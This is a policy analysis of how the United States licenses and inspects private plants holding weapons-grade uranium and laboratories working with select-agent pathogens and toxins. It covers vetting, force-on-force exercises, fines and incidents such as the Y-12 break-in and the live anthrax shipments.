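In February 1973 the AEC proposed stricter rules that would require licensees to search people, packages and vehicles, improve their guards and alarms, and arrange help from the local police. Its broader aim was to make it impossible to steal the most dangerous material without "launching a significant armed attack". Companies replied that they could not plan for an "unnamed and ill-defined threat", and GAO agreed that the AEC needed to be more specific. A plant manager cannot decide how many guards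 to hire without knowing how many attackers to expect.

The 1970 storage rule did not apply to material in transit, which was outside the plant's fences and away from its guards. The Department of Transportation, the NRC and the Department of Energy came to share responsibility for shipments. GAO's *Federal Actions Are Needed To Improve Safety and Security of Nuclear Materials* (1979) found that all three could strengthen their security procedures and that inspections did not adequately ensure that containers met federal safety specifications.

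### A separate regulator

In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. From January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected private nuclear firms, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's research, production and weapons work. Public criticism of the AEC had mainly concerned reactor safety, but the NUMEC case shows the same conflict between promoting the industry and regulating it. Gilinsky and Mattson argue that the AEC persuaded the FBI not to open a criminal investigation because publicity would have exposed the AEC's weak control over private firms and hurt its efforts to promote nuclear power. Both are former NRC officials who took part in the later dispute, so they are not neutral. Still, the AEC had praised NUMEC's progress and needed the industry to grow, which made it poorly placed to investigate whether the company had lost enough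 uranium for a bomb.

The NRC was not candid about the missing uranium at first, even though it had no role in promoting nuclear power. In February 1976 a senior CIA official, Carl Duckett, told a small group at the NRC that the CIA believed the uranium had gone to Israel. In July 1977 the NRC's executive director, Lee Gossick, nevertheless told a congressional subcommittee that there was no evidence of any significant theft. Victor Gilinsky, then an NRC commissioner, objected that he did not share that view and had told Gossick so. The dispute led to an internal investigation, *Inquiry Into Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues, 1978).

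The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, thought "no conclusive evidence" was probably the better wording for NUMEC. He also concluded that the NRC had to assume a diversion could have occurred and design its rules accordingly. The 1955 policy had presumed that licensees were prudent, but under Hendrie's approach they would have to guard against theft even if nobody could prove that one had ever happened.

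## Inspection and clearance at the two private plants that hold weapons-grade uranium, 1980 to 2026

The licenses of the two private plants that handle weapons-grade uranium are now based on Hendrie's assumption that theft is possible. BWXT owns both plants, one in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel material for the Navy's reactors and one in Lynchburg, Virginia, that makes the reactors. In 2007 the plants had permission to store a combined 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, enough for thousands of weapons, according to *GAO Report* (2007), a statement by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight (POGO).

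### Clearing the company

Much naval fuel technology is secret, so a company licensed to hold the uranium also needs a facility clearance, the government's permission to hold classified information at a particular site. The NRC's *Processing facility clearance* sets out the procedure. The company submits its security plan and details of any foreign ownership. The NRC reviews security at the site, the company's key managers apply for personal clearances, and the company appoints a US citizen on its staff as security officer.

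The NRC sets no fixed limit on foreign ownership, such as a maximum percentage of shares. It considers how sensitive the information is, how much influence foreigners have over the company, whether the company has obeyed the relevant laws, the threat from foreign intelligence, and any security agreements with other countries. It might therefore accept an investor from a close ally but not one from a hostile country. The company must report significant changes within 30 days, including new shareholders, directors and debts. Debts matter because a lender can also put pressure on a company.

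Only one agency takes the lead on classified information at each site. It may be the NRC, the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense or the CIA. The NRC can accept a clearance that one of the others has granted.

A change of owner needs the NRC's written consent as well. In December 2008 the agency let Babcock & Wilcox, the group that later became BWXT, take control of the Erwin plant. Nobody asked for a hearing, according to the NRC's *Notice of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Consent to Indirect Transfer of Control* (2009). In 2010 Babcock & Wilcox separated from its parent company, McDermott International. The NRC approved that change about two months after the application, in an order included in its *Notice of Opportunity To Request a Hearing and Provide Written Comments* (2010).

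The 2008 purchase put both plants under one owner. The NRC had to decide whether the transfer met the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act, which mainly concern safety and security. The NRC's role did not include deciding whether the Navy should depend on a single company for both stages of the work.

### Two approvals for one worker

Employees may need two separate approvals, each with two levels. One is a security clearance for classified information, under *Access Authorization* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The other lets them work near the uranium, under the same code's *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access*. The approvals address different risks, since a process operator could steal uranium without knowing any secrets, and an engineer could memorize a fuel design without handling the material.

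| Level | What it allows | Investigation | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Restricted Data marked Confidential, and most other information up to Secret | Tier 3 | 10 years |
| Q | Restricted Data and other information up to Secret | Tier 5 | 5 years |
| R | Entering the plant's protected area without an escort | Tier 3 | 10 years |
| U | Jobs from which a person could steal uranium or commit dangerous sabotage | Tier 5 | 5 years |

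The government's standard background investigation is Tier 3 for a Secret clearance and Tier 5 for a Top Secret clearance. Tier 5 is more thorough, and investigators normally interview the applicant and people who know him or her.

The NRC adopted the U and R authorizations in November 1980. A temporary worker had shown the danger from insiders in January 1979, when he or she stole two containers of low-enriched uranium from a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, and demanded $100,000 for its return. But the new rules took years to apply in full. A 1985 revision gave licensees until that December to tell the NRC which jobs needed which authorization.

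A job requires a U authorization if its holder could steal material alone, by ordering or forcing someone to help, or together with a person who has no U. If the plant classifies its jobs correctly, any successful conspiracy must include at least one U holder, who has passed the deeper investigation. Two U holders could still work together, which is one reason the plant also needs searches, alarms and material accounting.

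Every guard needs a U clearance. So do managers who can direct the guards or change security procedures, anyone who may be alone with the material, the drivers and escorts of shipments, and the people who plan shipment routes. Some guards also need a Q clearance because their rounds give them access to especially sensitive information about making naval fuel, according to the NRC's *Protective personnel*.

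Each new application requires a fee equal to the price of the investigation plus 90.2 percent for the NRC's own costs, so the fee for a $5,000 investigation would be $9,510. If a worker already has an equivalent federal clearance, the NRC can usually rely on it and charge $95. The two approvals are legally separate but often rely on the same investigation.

### Refusals and appeals

The law sets fixed disqualifications for people who want to work with select agents, but it gives the NRC much more discretion over clearances. *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Restricted Data*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists 13 kinds of adverse information, including espionage, sympathetic association with terrorists, criminal convictions, drug use, heavy drinking and lying on the questionnaire. The last of the 13 covers anything else that suggests a person is unreliable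 or open to pressure. None of these leads to automatic refusal, because officials must reach a "comprehensive, common-sense judgment" on all the facts.

The same appeal procedure covers the NRC's decisions on secrets and on material:

1. The NRC sends the person a letter with the allegations, in as much detail as national security permits.
2. The person has 20 days to request a hearing, and must answer each allegation under oath.
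3. An attorney with no connection to the person's employer holds a closed hearing. The person may bring a lawyer, call witnesses and cross-examine most of those on the other side.
4. If the attorney recommends refusal, the person has five days to ask for a review by a panel of three, two of them from outside the security field.
5. A senior NRC official makes the final decision.

The procedure's main weakness for the employee is that it allows secret evidence. This can include statements from a confidential informant whom the employee never gets to question, and classified records that the employee may see only in summary. In those cases the NRC's commissioners must make any final refusal themselves. They can also skip the whole procedure if they decide it would be inconsistent with national security.

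The hearing attorney and the panel must ignore the effect of losing the person's services, but the official who decides must consider it. This separates the finding about the person's reliability from the question of how much the person is needed. As a result, a scarce specialist may get a clearance that a replaceable worker with the same record would be denied.

### An inspector with an office in the plant

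In 1979 the NRC amended its rules so that it could require fuel plants to provide an office for an inspector stationed there. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections* (2014), the plant supplies the space rent-free, with heating, cleaning and enough privacy that staff can't see or overhear the inspector's work. The suggested size is 250 square feet. After the usual identity and safety checks, the inspector has "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's. The NRC may also inspect records and the uranium itself, and can run its own tests or require the company to run them.

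The NRC's *BWXT Nuclear Operations Group, Inc* (2024) describes three months of inspections at Lynchburg. A senior resident inspector and two visiting colleagues walked through the plant, questioned operators and checked equipment after maintenance. They read the log of human errors in material accounting and watched a company engineer audit work at a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling material. In March they observed an emergency exercise in which staff took a supposedly contaminated victim to the local hospital. They found no violations of more than minor significance.

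Most of the work described in the report was about safety. The worst likely accident at these plants is a criticality, a chain reaction that can kill people nearby with a burst of radiation. It can happen if too much uranium collects in a container of the wrong shape, so the inspectors spent much of their time on tanks, drains and the spacing of fuel pieces.

A permanent inspector can still miss a mistake in a calculation. In October 2023 BWXT discovered that it had used wrong assumptions in 2012 when it decided where to put Lynchburg's criticality alarms. In some areas, the alarms could not have detected the smallest accident they were meant to detect. The NRC had not found the error in 11 years.

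### The attack a plant must be able to defeat

In response to the industry's complaint that the attacker was undefined, the NRC created the design basis threat, which describes the attackers a licensee must be able to defeat. Power reactors and Category I plants must guard against sabotage, and Category I plants must also prevent theft of a formula quantity. The published rule describes a well-trained team with automatic weapons and possibly help from an insider. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret.

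The NRC tests the guards with mock armed attacks, called force-on-force exercises. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*, which covers 2024, inspectors first tour the site, study the guards' positions and play out attacks on a model of the plant. They then design scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock attack team carries out the scenarios with simulated weapons, and at a fuel plant it may try to steal uranium. One group of guards fights the mock attackers while another protects the real plant.

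These exercises test a plant far better than the AEC's inspections did in the early 1970s. But the guards being tested know an attack is coming, because a second shift has to cover for them, so the exercises can't show how they would react without warning.

A plant can also pass a security test because the test assumes too weak an attacker. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO, formerly the General Accounting Office) compared the NRC's design basis threat with the Department of Energy's standard for its own sites. According to POGO, GAO concluded that the department's standard was considerably tougher, although both applied to weapons-grade uranium. The NRC appeared to have based its standard partly on what the industry "considered feasible to defend against", and did not think that the intelligence agencies' estimate of the threat to weapons sites applied to its licensees. POGO's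 director said that the NRC's standard assumed about half as many attackers, with less lethal weapons.

The NRC has long maintained that private guards can reasonably be expected to repel attacks only up to a certain size, and that the police and the military must deal with anything larger. That division of work is fair, but it doesn't justify different protection for the same material, since the consequences of a theft don't depend on who owns the building. If private guards could not meet the government's standard, the government could have given them better weapons, supplied its own guards, or moved the uranium. The two agencies took six months to agree on a four-page public version of GAO's 40-page report. Both standards remain secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap has closed since.

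### Results in 2024

The NRC publishes combined results for power reactors and the two Category I plants. The reactors account for most of them.

| | Power reactors | Category I plants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security inspections | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Findings | 121 | 2 | 123 |
| Findings above the lowest severity | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Force-on-force exercises | 36 | 2 | 38 |

Each of the 19 force-on-force inspections consisted of two exercises, for a total of 38. Guards defended their sites effectively in 34 of them. The other four were indeterminate, meaning that something distorted the exercise so badly that the NRC could not judge the outcome. One of the inspections took place at a Category I plant. The NRC's summary counts that inspection as a single exercise, but the total of 38 includes both of its exercises.

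The fuel plants had only two findings, which is mildly encouraging. Both concerned the performance, testing and maintenance of security equipment, the area that also produced the most violations there in 2022 and 2023. But the number of findings depends on what inspectors look for. Cybersecurity accounted for 56 of the 121 findings at reactors, where the NRC began routine cybersecurity inspections only in 2022. None of the ten inspections listed for the Category I plants was specifically about cybersecurity.

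The NRC now plans to run one exercise per inspection instead of two, and to look more closely at the exercises that licensees run themselves. It says that this will reduce inspection hours while keeping an appropriate level of oversight. If the change applies to the fuel plants, it will thin out what is already a small sample. Each plant has an inspection every three years, so over nine years the two plants would have six exercises instead of 12. Suppose that a well-planned attack would succeed one time in five. If the exercises are independent, the chance that the guards win every one of them, and the weakness goes unnoticed, is:

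- with 12 exercises: 0.8¹² ≈ 7 percent;
- with six exercises: 0.8⁶ ≈ 26 percent.

Exercises run by the company could make up for part of this loss if the company is as eager as the NRC to find its weaknesses.

### Fines and a sole supplier

The NRC can issue a notice of violation, impose a fine, or order a license changed, suspended or revoked. In August 2023 it proposed fining BWXT $87,500 for the failure of two safety controls at Lynchburg, an air gap and an overflow line, both meant to prevent a serious accident. The company had already taken the waste tank involved out of service and unblocked its drain in January 2023. It then checked similar drains across the plant, and inspectors closed the case in early 2024.

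The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Fuel Cycle Facilities* shows that penalties at Lynchburg have been small. In 2008 the agency proposed $32,500 after uranium solution spilled from a vacuum cleaner on a forklift. In 2010 it proposed $35,000 because the plant had waited more than two hours to declare an alert after losing controls against a chain reaction. That year the company also paid $32,500 to settle a case over an acid spill that had injured a worker's eye. With the 2023 fine, the total is $187,500 in 16 years. All four cases were about safety. The NRC does not publish the details of security violations, so the public can't judge how it punishes them.

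A company that cared only about fines would skip a precaution whenever:

cost of the precaution > chance that the NRC finds out × fine

A company that weighed only the expected penalty, with a fine of $87,500 and a 50 percent chance of being caught, would skip any precaution that cost more than $43,750, which is less than an engineer's yearly pay. The 2023 fine was about 0.006 percent of a single $1.5 billion contract that BWXT won two years later. Fines this small can hardly deter BWXT by themselves. They are probably useful mainly because they put a violation on the public record and bring it to the attention of senior managers and the Navy, which can cut the company's fees.

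The NRC's strongest sanction is to revoke a plant's license, but revoking either one would stop the supply of naval fuel, because the two plants do different work and neither could easily replace the other. The NRC and the operators both know this, so a threat of permanent closure is not very credible.

A temporary shutdown is a more believable threat, and the NRC has used one. At the end of 2009, the Erwin plant suspended production after a series of safety problems, including an unexpected chemical reaction that October. The NRC formalized the suspension in January 2010 and let the plant restart one process at a time from March. The Navy could tolerate a delay of a few months, but the company's production lines sat idle until it satisfied the regulator. This gave Erwin's managers a much stronger reason to fix the problems than a fine the size of Lynchburg's would have.

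### The spill that the public did not hear about

On 6 March 2006 about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked from a pipe at Erwin, ran through a glovebox and spread across the floor. The spill injured nobody, but it could have started a chain reaction if enough of the solution had collected in the glovebox or a nearby elevator pit. The NRC later judged that such an accident would probably have killed or seriously sickened at least one worker.

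People in Erwin learned of the spill more than a year later, when the NRC described it in a report to Congress. The agency had withheld almost all its documents about the plant since 2004, at the request of the Navy's reactor program. It also kept secret the February 2007 order that changed the company's obligations in response to the spill, so residents could not use their right to ask for a hearing. After members of Congress protested, the commissioners voted that summer to release many of the documents.

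The Navy had a good reason to protect fuel designs and guard positions, but the policy also covered ordinary safety information. The plant's neighbors had an obvious interest in knowing that a pipe had leaked, and that information would have been of little use to a thief. The secrecy also protected the NRC and the company from criticism, which made it harder to trust their judgment about what to withhold. The NRC now publishes most safety inspection reports for both plants and withholds the details of security violations. This division is more sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether the plants meet the license requirements for preventing theft.

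### The break-in at Y-12

State ownership would not necessarily have made the uranium safer. The government owns the Y-12 complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which holds the country's main store of HEU and was subject to the tougher standard in the 2007 comparison. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through Y-12's fences and reached the wall of the storage building. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with human blood and struck it with hammers before a guard arrived.

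The Department of Energy's inspector general found that the alarms had worked but that guards were used to false alarms. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for about six months. One contractor managed the site and maintained the cameras, while another supplied the guards, so neither was responsible for the whole system. The managing contractor was a partnership led by Babcock & Wilcox, which also owned the plants at Lynchburg and Erwin.

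The protesters did not get into the building, and thieves would have faced further barriers. Still, the tougher standard had done little good at a site where nobody repaired the camera. Y-12 had also run force-on-force exercises, but the inspector general had found that guards saw the attack scenarios before one exercise in 2003.

As the owner of Y-12, the government had the advantage of being able to replace its contractors and keep the site operating. The guard company lost its contract within months of the break-in. In 2014 a new contractor took over the whole site, though the competition for that contract had begun before the break-in. The NRC could not replace the operator in this way at Erwin or Lynchburg, where BWXT owns the buildings and employs the staff.

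### A private plant to enrich uranium for the Navy

The United States has not produced highly enriched uranium (HEU) for more than 40 years, according to BWXT, and the Navy's fuel comes from old stocks. The last American plant able to enrich uranium for defense purposes stopped operating in May 2013. In September 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, gave BWXT, without a competing supplier, a $1.5 billion contract to rebuild the country's ability to enrich uranium for defense.

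In April 2026 BWXT notified the NRC that it would apply for a license to build an enrichment plant next to its existing plant at Erwin, according to Power Magazine's *BWXT Initiates NRC Pre-Application Process for HEU Enrichment Facility in Erwin, Tennessee* (2026). BWXT expects to apply in early 2027 and to start producing HEU for naval reactors in about 2035. A company spokesperson said the licensed plant would be separate from a pilot plant BWXT is building for the government, according to Exchange Monitor's *BWXT works with NRC to license new nuclear facility*.

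BWXT chose Erwin partly because the site already has security systems and trained staff. Inspectors would face a different problem at the new plant, because it would turn uranium that is not weapons-usable into material that is. They would have to verify how much the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, had produced and at what enrichment. The centrifuge design is also sensitive, because a country that obtained it could make its own HEU. BWXT would ordinarily need liability insurance for the new plant, which it does not need for its existing plant next door.

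The government would then rely on one company to enrich the uranium, turn it into fuel and build the reactors that use it. The existing Erwin plant's license expires on 31 August 2037, according to the NRC's *NFS* page, about two years after the new plant is due to open. By then the NRC would find it even harder to refuse a renewal.

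## Select agents: licensing work with dangerous pathogens, 1995 to 2026

The NRC oversees two private plants that hold weapons-grade uranium, whereas hundreds of universities, companies and public laboratories work with bacteria, viruses and toxins that could be used as weapons. Until the late 1990s, no federal agency had a list of these organizations. The government built the current licensing system in three steps, each after a case that the existing rules had done nothing to stop.

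### From a mail order to registration

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory technician with links to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a nonprofit supplier of microbes. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The supplier sent the vials but grew suspicious when Harris called to complain about slow delivery, and the police recovered them from his car. Possessing the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud, and he received probation.

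Congress responded in April 1996 with a law requiring controls on the transfer of listed agents. It was the first of the three laws that Weyant (2008), a CDC official, listed as the program's legal basis. From 1997, a laboratory had to register if it shipped or received a listed agent. This closed the route Harris had used, but a laboratory that already had anthrax and did not transfer it did not have to register, so existing stocks went unrecorded.

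In fall 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. The letters killed five people, made 17 others ill and cost an estimated $5 billion or more, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). There was no register of holders, so the FBI had to find out which laboratories had the strain. In October 2001, Congress barred several categories of "restricted persons", such as convicted felons and fugitives, from possessing select agents. In June 2002 it required everyone who held a listed agent to register, and ordered a national database of agents and holders. CDC's rules under that law (42 CFR part 73) took effect in February 2003.

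### The approved scientist

The FBI's main suspect, Bruce Ivins, was a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, who had permission to work with anthrax. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that he had acted alone in sending the letters. No court tested that conclusion, and in 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the spores came from.

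The case exposed a weakness in the rules whether or not Ivins was guilty. He had passed the FBI's check and held a security clearance. A panel that reviewed his psychiatric records reported in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from both the clearance and the work. Nobody responsible for his access had pursued those records.

In July 2010 President Obama ordered the agencies to designate a "Tier 1" of agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. He also warned in the order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research or other legitimate activities". *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), published in the Federal Register, created the tier and its extra security requirements. CDC's rules now place 13 entries in Tier 1, including anthrax, plague, smallpox, Ebola and botulinum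 toxin.

### The list, the certificate and the responsible official

*Select Agents and Toxins*, CDC's rules in the eCFR, lists 44 agents and toxins that could severely threaten public health, eight of which also threaten animals. The Department of Agriculture keeps another list of animal and plant diseases. The Departments of Health and Human Services and Agriculture must review the lists every two years.

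A certificate of registration covers one physical location, named agents and specified activities, and the holder needs approval before changing any of these. Officials approved 960 such amendments in 2024, and more than half modified a research project, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. The regulator therefore tracks what scientists do with the organisms as well as where they keep them.

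For a private company, the FBI also checks the firm itself, anyone who owns at least half of it, and anyone who manages the agents or the staff who handle them. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from this check. An investor with 49 percent of the shares and no managerial role would not be checked either, whereas the NRC considers foreign influence over a uranium plant at any level of ownership.

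Each organization must appoint a "responsible official" with the authority to enforce the rules. The official must be physically present at the site, inspect every registered room at least once a year, and tell staff how to report problems anonymously to federal inspectors general. If the official leaves, the organization may keep using its agents only if it appoints another approved person. This gives the regulator someone to hold to account at a university, where it can otherwise be hard to tell who has authority over a laboratory.

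### The FBI's check

Nobody may have access to a select agent without approval. "Access" includes the ability to get hold of one, so a cleaner who could open the storage freezer needs approval or a constant escort. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), the applicant sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, whose analysts search criminal, immigration, military, mental health and terrorism records. The FBI reports the result to CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which grants or refuses access.

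This "security risk assessment" resembles a security clearance in name more than in method.

| | Security risk assessment | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What it opens | Pathogens and toxins | Classified information |
| Evidence | Fingerprints and electronic records | Records, and for higher levels interviews with the applicant and others |
| Test | Mostly a fixed list of legal disqualifications | An overall judgment of reliability |
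| Foreign citizens | Eligible if lawfully in the country, with exceptions for some nationalities | Normally ineligible |

The disqualifications include any conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, commitment to a mental institution and a dishonorable discharge. Officials may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Otherwise they have little room for judgment. A scientist who smoked marijuana in the past year is barred even if state law allowed it, but heavy debts or threats to a colleague don't count unless they led to something on the list. Fixed criteria make the decisions predictable and limit the scope for prejudice, but they also make approval only weak evidence that a person is trustworthy.

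By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 checks and restricted 500 people, about one for every 177 checks. The rate may be low because people with disqualifying records seldom apply. Approval lasts up to three years, but the FBI receives automatic notice if an approved person is arrested. A refused applicant has 180 days to appeal and stays barred while the appeal is pending, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*. All four people who appealed in 2024 lost.

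### Suitability for the most dangerous agents

For Tier 1 agents, the employer must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it afterward, because the FBI's check does not include that judgment. Staff must report any incident or condition that could make them or a colleague unsafe to work with the agents, and they receive a yearly briefing on insider threats.

These requirements address the failure in the Ivins case fairly directly, but they govern only the procedure and leave the employer to decide who is suitable, with no set standard. A small laboratory may have to assess the scientist whose grants pay for it, and colleagues may hesitate to report a friend over a divorce or a bout of depression. In 2024, 119 organizations, just over half of those registered, were responsible for such a program.

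Tier 1 laboratories also need at least three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they do. Each laboratory bases its security plan on its own risk assessment, whereas the NRC defines the attacker that uranium plants must defend against. The rules for smallpox are stricter. Anyone with unescorted access to it needs a Top Secret clearance in addition to the usual vetting, and the site needs a fourth barrier and its own security force at all times.

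### Inspections, reports and penalties

In 2024, the latest year with annual figures, 39 of the 230 registered organizations were commercial firms and 12 were private nonprofits. Firms accounted for about 13 percent of all access approvals. No firm had a laboratory at the highest containment level; federal agencies, two universities and one nonprofit operated those laboratories.

Inspectors may arrive without warning and copy any relevant record. Of the 196 inspections in 2024, 141 were "verification" visits, which focus on the parts of a registration where violations are most likely. In 2025 the program issued 164 final inspection reports, each taking an average of 19 business days against a target of 30, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. It met that target on average despite a lapse in its departments' funding that fall.

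Organizations must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A release includes exposing a worker, so a needle prick or an animal bite can count. The 273 releases reported in 2024 led laboratories to monitor or treat 945 people, none of whom fell ill. Of those people, 69 worked at registered laboratories and 876 at unregistered ones, typically places that test samples from patients. Licensing can do little to prevent exposures at unregistered laboratories, because they often happen before anyone knows that a select agent is present.

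The 2002 law allowed up to five years in prison, and civil penalties of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a laboratory. Officials did not suspend or revoke any registration in 2024, but they referred one organization for a possible fine over its inventory and records. In 2007, CDC suspended select agent work at Texas A&M University after the university failed to report an employee's infection with *Brucella*, a livestock bacterium. The university paid $1 million in 2008, more than five times the total the NRC sought from BWXT at Lynchburg over 16 years.

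The government can credibly threaten to suspend select agent work because it rarely depends on any one laboratory. It could close a university's plague research for a year without much effect on national defense, but it could not do the same to the only supplier of naval fuel.

### Accounting for something that grows

The kind of balance that a uranium plant calculates fails for a living organism, because the stock can grow without any delivery. If a bacterium divides every *d* hours, a sample of *N₀* cells becomes, after *t* hours:

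N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

A thousand cells dividing once an hour, with enough nutrients, would become about 17 billion in a day. A thief needs only a trace on a swab, so counting vials would not reveal the theft.

Laboratories have also struggled to keep accurate counts of their vials. In 2009 the laboratory where Ivins had worked checked its freezers and found more than 9,200 vials that were not recorded in its database, out of about 70,000. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials had disappeared. His report brought dozens of FBI agents to Lubbock. Butler then said he had destroyed the vials by accident, but later withdrew that statement. Nobody has established what happened to them. A jury acquitted Butler of lying to the FBI but convicted him of other offenses, including an unlicensed shipment of plague samples to Tanzania.

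The eCFR rules therefore focus largely on people and places. Laboratories must record who entered each area with select agents, when, and with which escort, as well as who took a sample out of storage and why. A complete audit of stored samples is required only when a collection moves, when its lead scientist arrives or leaves, or after a theft or loss. If someone later finds a stolen strain, these records can narrow the list of suspects, but they can't reveal that an approved person took a few cells during routine work.

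The nine losses reported in 2024 suggest that much of the system's effort goes into paperwork. One laboratory recovered its sample, and the other eight cases resulted from poor records, such as samples that staff had used or destroyed without updating the inventory. That is reassuring about those samples, but an inventory that produces mostly false alarms is also a poor way to detect a real theft.

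Old stocks can be missing from the records. In July 2014 government scientists clearing a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. A proposal in the Federal Register (2024) included a requirement to report discoveries of select agents, but in August 2026 CDC's rules still had no separate provision for such discoveries.

### Amounts, weakened strains and genes

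Because bacteria and viruses can multiply, the rules set no minimum quantity for them, and even a single viable cell counts. Toxins can't multiply, so the rules set thresholds that work rather like the five kilograms for uranium. A lead scientist may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin without registering. The limit applies to each lead scientist, so a department with ten of them could lawfully hold several times the threshold. Anyone who transfers these smaller amounts must still identify the recipient and document a legitimate need.

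Officials can exclude a weakened strain from the select agent rules if they find that it no longer poses a severe threat. The exclusion ends if someone restores the strain's virulence. Exclusions save vaccine researchers a good deal of money, but an excluded strain can still harm some people. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after being infected with an excluded strain of plague. The strain was weak because it could not take up iron efficiently, and Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that overloads the body with iron. His death does not contradict the program's statement that no laboratory worker has died from select agent work since 2003, because the strain was not legally a select agent.

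The rules cover DNA or RNA that can give rise to an infectious listed virus, genes that can produce a listed toxin, and genetically modified versions of listed agents. For some viruses, the genome alone is enough to start an infection. In 2024, the discovery most often reported to CDC was genetic material of eastern equine encephalitis virus, with 338 cases, mostly from animals and insects. Laboratories that monitor mosquitoes for disease had produced this regulated material while testing for the virus.

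The rules govern physical molecules but not information about their genetic sequence. Anyone may read the published genome of the smallpox virus. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook University made infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, and in 2018 a Canadian team described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA fragments. Few people had the skill to do this work, but it showed that securing every stored sample would not cut off the supply. The program controls existing samples best and becomes less effective as new ones get easier to make.

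Even at a registered laboratory, a few experiments need approval in advance, including giving an agent resistance to a drug that doctors use against it. In 2024 the program received and approved two such requests, both to make versions of botulinum toxin. This requirement is the closest the rules come to regulating what a scientist might create rather than what a laboratory already has. It still depends on the list of agents, so an experiment that makes an unlisted microbe more dangerous generally needs no approval from the program.

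### Live anthrax sent as dead

A select agent loses that status once it is killed, so laboratories can ship dead samples without the usual controls. They use these samples to test detectors and train staff. The exclusion is sensible as long as the samples are actually dead.

In June 2014 a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a method that did not reliably kill them, then passed them to less secure laboratories without running the sterility test for long enough. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, though none fell ill. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had shipped as dead. Dugway had irradiated the spores, but the dose did not kill them all, and follow-up tests missed the survivors. Its samples had reached nearly 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad over more than a decade.

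These experienced government laboratories had approved staff, so better vetting would have made no difference. They had assumed that their method of killing the agent worked. In a 2016 audit, GAO counted 21 incidents since 2003 in which laboratories had failed to kill an agent completely, while the select agent program had identified only ten.

Rules adopted in January 2017 closed much of the gap. A laboratory must now test for survivors to prove that its method kills the pathogen, review the method every year, investigate any failure, and include a certificate signed by the lead scientist with each shipment. The controls had been weakest at the decision that a sample no longer needed them, which is a reason for caution about exclusions in general.

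### Regulators with laboratories of their own

CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the program and also operate laboratories registered with it, including the CDC laboratory that mishandled anthrax in 2014. To reduce this conflict of interest, each agency leads inspections of the other's laboratories. This helps, but each may be lenient because the other will soon inspect it. GAO concluded in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) that the program was still not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw, and that it had not assessed the risks this created.

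Britain separated inspector from customer more completely after an accident. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped through leaking drains at Pirbright, in southern England, where a government-funded institute and the vaccine company Merial shared a site. The environment and agriculture department licensed work with the virus and was also a major customer of the institute. The outbreak cost the government about £47 million and the livestock industry perhaps £100 million. Inspection and enforcement then moved to the Health and Safety Executive, an independent safety regulator.

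The American departments have also been careless with their own laboratory equipment. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, examined how the Department of Agriculture and the Department of Health and Human Services dispose of it. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’* reports that the departments sold 1,316 items between 2022 and 2025 without assessing whether buyers might use them to make a weapon. Nine were subject to export controls. GAO investigators using false identities obtained four items that experts considered risky. The departments track every transfer of a select agent, but the select agent rules don't cover equipment such as freeze dryers, and the departments had no comparable check on who bought it.

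### What the rules cost research

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. They found more papers, more authors and wider collaboration after 2002, but each paper took two to five times as much federal funding as before. The laws did not cause the exodus of scientists from the field that many had feared.

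It is harder to say how much of the added cost came from regulation. Spending on defense against biological weapons rose enormously after the letters, and some of it paid for new buildings and for product development that yields few papers. Such a rapid increase would probably have lowered the number of papers per dollar even without the rules. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the research survived than of how much compliance cost.

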